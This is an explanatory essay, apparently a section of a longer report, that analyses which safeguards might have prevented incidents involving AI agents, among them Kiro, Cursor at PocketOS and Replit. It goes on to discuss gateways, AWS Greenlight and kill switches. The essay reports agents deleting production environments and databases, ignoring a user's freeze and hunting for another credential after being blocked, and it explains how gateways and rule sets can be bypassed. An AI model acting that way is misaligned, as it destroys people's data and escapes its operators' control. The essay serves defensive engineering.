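Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends this arrangement in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says AWS already sells the parts for it. But she told Observer that it gets harder when a company's agents run across several clouds and suppliers, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved that problem.

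A separate identity would have helped with Kiro only if the agent's role had excluded permission to delete the environment. If Kiro's task was to repair a production system, it would have needed some access to production, but restarting servers and changing settings doesn't require permission to delete everything. Amazon says the role was broader than expected, so the table's "prevents" entry rests largely on Amazon's explanation.

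Giving the agent a separate identity would not have been enough to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, because Cursor found a different credential in a file and Railway checked only whether that token was valid. PocketOS would have needed a token that could only manage domains, or would have had to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, recommends having the infrastructure attach an identity to each request so that the agent can't choose which one to present. This works only if the receiving system checks that identity, and PocketOS's supplier was a separate company.

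The Meta entry is uncertain for another reason. The engineer using the agent might still have copied its answer into the forum thread if the agent had lacked permission to post there.

The 5 March outage reportedly involved no agent, so an agent's identity is irrelevant. Blocking the operator from releasing changes outside the formal process could have prevented the outage, but mainly by forcing the change through review and validation, which the table covers separately.

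### Would a second person have stopped Kiro?

The engineer reportedly thought their permissions were narrower than they were, and so may not have realised that Kiro could affect production. If the control plane had held Kiro's deletion for a colleague's approval, a notice that the command needed approval because it would change production could have corrected that belief before anyone had to judge whether the deletion was the right repair.

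The colleague would then have seen a request to delete the environment behind a service that customers were using. It takes little specialist knowledge to recognize that this would cause an outage while the agent rebuilt the environment. The colleague could have asked for a smaller repair, or told the engineer to have Kiro build and test the replacement before deleting the original.

Requiring a colleague's approval works only if the colleague sees the deletion itself. Approving an hour's access to production, or a vague proposal to clean up the environment, would not have been enough. The rule also has to cover emergency roles, since an exemption may have let the engineer act alone.

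Reviewers can stop paying attention even when an approval step is well designed. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Brandwine, of Amazon's security team, says human approval is not necessarily "the gold standard". He compares it to an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm at first but stops doing so after weeks of false ones. But requests to delete a live environment should be rare enough that a colleague would still read them, so an enforced second approval would probably have stopped the deletion.

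### Why it might not have stopped the error of 2 March

In the 2 March outage, an engineer very probably followed advice that Amazon Q had drawn from an outdated wiki page. A colleague reviewing the change would have had to question the advice itself to catch the error, because the change would have matched the advice.

If the colleague had opened the same wiki page or asked Amazon Q the same question, the answer would have looked like independent confirmation. Suppose seven in ten reviewers would check the change this way and approve it, while the other three would check the live system and notice the problem half the time. Requiring a second approval would then stop the error only 15% of the time. If all ten checked the live system, it would stop the error half the time, without anyone becoming more careful or skilled.

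The entry is "cannot be told" rather than "no effect" because a reviewer who knew the delivery system well might have recognised that the page was out of date. It's also unclear whether a colleague reviewed the actual change. Amazon's ordinary release process includes peer review, so somebody may already have approved it, in which case requiring an approval would have changed nothing.

### Other entries open to dispute

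Of the safeguards rated "prevents" in the table, the source-age check for 2 March is the least certain. If the tool couldn't have used the old page until the page's owner confirmed it, it would not have given that advice from that page. But the check could fail if a recent typo correction made the page look current, or if the owner confirmed the page without reading it. And if Amazon Q misread the page, it might have made the same mistake with an up-to-date version.

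The case for automated validation is stronger for the 5 March outage. According to Amazon's internal documents, the change had no automated validation, and a test that places an order would probably have caught a fault that stopped 99% of orders. However, some faults appear only under real traffic, and the public accounts don't describe this one in enough detail to rule that out.

A staged rollout would probably have reduced the damage on 2 March, since Amazon says its systems let the user's error spread further than it should have. The fault produced about 1.6 million website errors as well as wrong delivery times. Alarms on the first few servers could have detected the website errors, though wrong delivery times alone might not have triggered an alarm.

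If delayed deletion had covered servers and settings as well as stored data, an engineer could have cancelled the deletion and restored the old environment. Cost Explorer would still have gone down when the environment went out of use. Restoring the environment would also have brought back whatever fault Kiro was trying to fix, but that was presumably a smaller problem than a 13-hour outage. The entries for PocketOS and Replit need less guesswork, because both recovered their data from surviving copies or earlier versions.

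Restoring a system doesn't correct the agent that damaged it. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University studied 95 failed agent runs and judged that returning the agent itself to its state before the error would have been enough to rescue 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These were benchmark tasks, so the numbers don't carry over directly to production incidents. But if an engineer restores a deleted environment and lets the agent continue with the same plan, the agent may delete it again.

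### Rules enforced outside the model

A safeguard is much weaker if it exists only as an instruction to the agent. Lemkin's freeze on Replit was text in a conversation, and the agent deleted the database anyway. AWS describes language models as "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms" and recommends fixed controls outside the agent, which it calls a security box. In the usual design, which AWS engineer Marc Brooker describes in a blog post (Brooker, 2026), the agent runs in an isolated environment and can reach anything outside it only through a program called a gateway.

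Suppose an agent at the invented online shop decides to delete the volume that holds the live orders:

1. The agent produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool, the action and the target.
2. The gateway receives the request and identifies the agent.
3. It compares the request with the shop's rules. AWS's gateway blocks everything by default, and each rule permits something specific.
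4. No rule lets this agent delete that volume, so the gateway refuses and the database never receives the command.

The gateway is ordinary software, so an agent can't get a refused request through by giving better reasons. AWS writes the rules for its gateway in Cedar, an open-source language it designed for people to read and for software to analyse. The gateway can block only the requests that pass through it. If an agent is running on an engineer's laptop with an open internet connection and finds a token in a file, it can send its command straight to the cloud provider.

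Checking each request separately also misses some kinds of harm. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS article, gives the examples of an agent that looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to it, and an agent that makes dozens of trades in a loop and exceeds the firm's risk limit. Each request passes the check, and the problem appears only in the sequence. AWS therefore added rules that depend on what the agent has already done.

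The shop might let its agent restart any checkout server, for example, but only one at a time. Without that limit, the agent could restart all ten within a minute and take the checkout offline, even though each command was permitted. Malhotra's budgets similarly limit how much an agent can do at once. The agent gets an allowance that runs down as it acts and refills over time, rather than a permission it either has or lacks. The size of the allowance can depend on how quickly the agent acts and how easily someone could reverse a mistake.

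### What AWS Greenlight can prove

Teams still have to write the rules and check that they are consistent. On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service meant to help with both. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a team selects its procedures, security standards, records of past tool calls and other material, and a language model drafts policies from them. Greenlight turns these policies into formal rules, flags conflicts and looks for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Approved rules run outside the agent, in AWS's gateway or in an open-source sandbox called Strands Box.

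The checking relies on automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. While a test tries particular cases, automated reasoning looks for any case that would break the rule. Shawn Bice, the AWS vice-president for AI services, used chess as an example in *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said the mathematics will find any legal sequence of moves that leaves the king open to capture, or prove that none exists.

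The shop might want to guarantee that no agent ever deletes a production volume. Suppose it has two rules:

- An agent may delete any volume with the label "temporary".
- An agent may change a volume's label.

Together, the rules allow an agent to label the live order volume "temporary" and then delete it, which is a counterexample to the guarantee. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and a tester who tried them one at a time might miss the problem. The shop can fix it by forbidding agents to edit the inventory or to delete any volume the inventory lists as production, whatever its label. A new search then finds no counterexample, which proves the guarantee for the system as the shop has described it.

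The description could still be wrong. If an engineer has listed the live volume in the inventory as a test copy, the agent can delete it without breaking a rule. The proof remains valid because it covers only volumes that the inventory lists as production. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* makes the more general point that proving a property within the model does not confirm that the system is safe in every respect or that the organisation chose the right rules. Bice accepts this limit and told the magazine that there is no miracle solution for AI safety.

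The policy can also be wrong. Greenlight drafts rules partly from a company's procedures and runbooks, which are written instructions for routine work and emergencies. If the shop's runbook still says that each server's limit should be 30, the service might draft a rule that requires 30, then correctly show that the agent can never set anything else. The outdated runbook would then do more harm than it did as advice, because the rule would block an agent that proposed the right limit. The team has to catch the error when it approves the rule. Reviewing a rule once is less work than reviewing every action, but a mistake in the rule affects every action it covers.

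According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the product's logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is reasonable if every action passes through the enforcement point and the software works as designed. But "no chance of misinterpretation" goes too far, because a language model drafts the policies and could misunderstand what the company meant. AWS's announcement of a related product, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), says the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

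Garman also argued that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The figure is closer to 37% if mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. But Greenlight blocks only mistakes that break a rule. If half of the agent's mistakes break a rule, and the agent recovers whenever Greenlight blocks one, its chance of completing the 1,000 steps correctly rises to about 61%. The remaining mistakes are wrong actions that the rules allow, which the proof doesn't address.

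AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade, for example to check whether its customers' storage is open to the internet, and this record counts in the technique's favour. But those questions have exact definitions. An airline that wants its agents never to leave a passenger stranded must first define "stranded", and two departments may disagree on the definition.

Most of the claims made for Greenlight at its launch came from AWS. Among the customers AWS named, Delta Air Lines intends to use the service to check that its agents follow company policies, and LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, wants a record of why its agents made each decision, but neither has reported results. Van der Hout's advice about large cloud providers also applies to Greenlight: when one company supplies the infrastructure, the agent software and the security controls, customers need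 independent ways to test whether the controls work. An outside team could try to make an agent break an approved rule, and could measure how often Greenlight drafts a rule that doesn't match what the company intended.

Greenlight could have blocked the deletions in the earlier incidents if it had covered those agents and nobody had written a rule allowing the deletions. It denies access to network destinations by default, so Cursor could not have reached Railway unless PocketOS had approved that connection. Greenlight would not have stopped the engineer who followed Amazon Q's advice on 2 March or the person who released the change on 5 March, because people's own actions don't pass through an agent's gateway.

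### Garman's argument against relying on a kill switch

On 23 November 2026, eight days before the launch, Garman published an essay on AI safety. Politicians were then debating a "kill switch" for AI systems. IT Brew reports that two members of Congress had introduced a bill in July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. Garman thought a kill switch should not be the main protection. He compared it to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort while the ordinary brakes and steering keep them safe on every journey.

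He proposes instead that companies build systems that control what happens regardless of what is running inside them. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) quotes him comparing AI models to water, which has no wish to enter a basement but will get in through any crack in the foundation. He wants companies to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. According to Hindustan Times, he writes that "At most, an agent should inherit the permissions of the human operating it", and that many agents should have far fewer.

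The incidents support much of this. A narrower token would have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, which a kill switch would have been too slow to stop. Cursor also searched for another credential after it hit an obstacle, which fits Garman's comparison to water.

But Kiro reportedly had exactly its operator's permissions, so Garman's maximum would not have stopped it from deleting the environment. Preventing the deletion would have required his further recommendation, that many agents should have less access than the people who run them. That recommendation fits awkwardly with Amazon's earlier argument that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual action. If an agent and an engineer with the same role posed the same risk, there would be less reason to restrict the agent further. Garman could reply that an agent usually has one task while an engineer has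 a whole job, so least privilege gives the agent less access without assuming that it is more dangerous. That would be a fair answer, but it would also mean that Kiro should not have had the engineer's role.

Permissions also do little to prevent authorised actions that turn out to be harmful, which presumably include the engineer's change on 2 March. Another AWS tool, Rex, limits what an agent's commands can do to the computer it runs on. TechRepublic's *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security* recommends adopting Rex but notes a similar gap, warning that it doesn't govern data security.

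Garman sells the kind of engineering he recommends, which is a reason to look for outside evidence but doesn't make his argument wrong. Tight permissions limit what an agent can do in its first few seconds, while a kill switch limits how long a fault can continue. The banks that Reuters described were using both.

### Hindsight and missing facts

Choosing the right safeguard is easy after an accident. Before December 2025, an engineer at Amazon would have had hundreds of possible failures to guard against and no particular reason to start with Cost Explorer. The table also includes only incidents that got past the existing safeguards and became public, so a safeguard that stops a hundred mistakes a year could look useless here.

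The claim that a safeguard would have prevented an incident also covers only the sequence of events that occurred. If a gateway had refused Kiro's deletion, the agent might have asked for help or tried a different repair that caused a different outage. Blocking a bad command doesn't correct the assumption behind it. AWS researchers have found that when agents reason for too long without checking the system they are working on, their assumptions about it become inaccurate, and they issue commands based on those assumptions (Fortune, 2026).

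Better post-mortems would settle many of the uncertain entries. Amazon could say which command Kiro issued and what its engineer saw beforehand. For the 2 March incident, it could say what the engineer changed and whether a colleague reviewed the change. Meta would need to publish the agent's answer, any source it had, and the setting the employee changed. Neither company would have to release customer data, although Meta might reasonably want to withhold details that could help an attacker.

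### The cost in speed

Every safeguard in the table delays or blocks some harmless work. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026) reports that an agent under very tight limits loses much of its usefulness, while one with too much freedom may behave in ways nobody anticipated. Julia White, the AWS marketing chief, told the magazine that companies lose part of the benefit they wanted from automation when employees have to check and approve an agent's actions. A safeguard that is too slow can also lead people to switch it off. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how its writer, while testing a coding agent, got annoyed by the repeated requests for permission and began giving blanket approval for many common commands.

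The shop can estimate how many orders it would lose by requiring a second approval for emergency repairs. Suppose its checkout is down, it normally receives 50 orders an hour, and a second approver takes 30 minutes to respond. The shop then loses about 25 orders while waiting for each approval. In the earlier example, an agent deleted the database at 8 pm and destroyed the records of 1,000 orders. If losing a record is about as bad as losing a sale, the rule is worth having as long as it prevents at least one such deletion in every 40 emergency repairs.

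If deletion is delayed and an engineer can cancel it within 12 minutes, the shop loses about ten orders instead of 1,000. Waiting for the second approver would then do more harm than the mistake, and the shop would do better to save that person's time for actions that nobody can undo.
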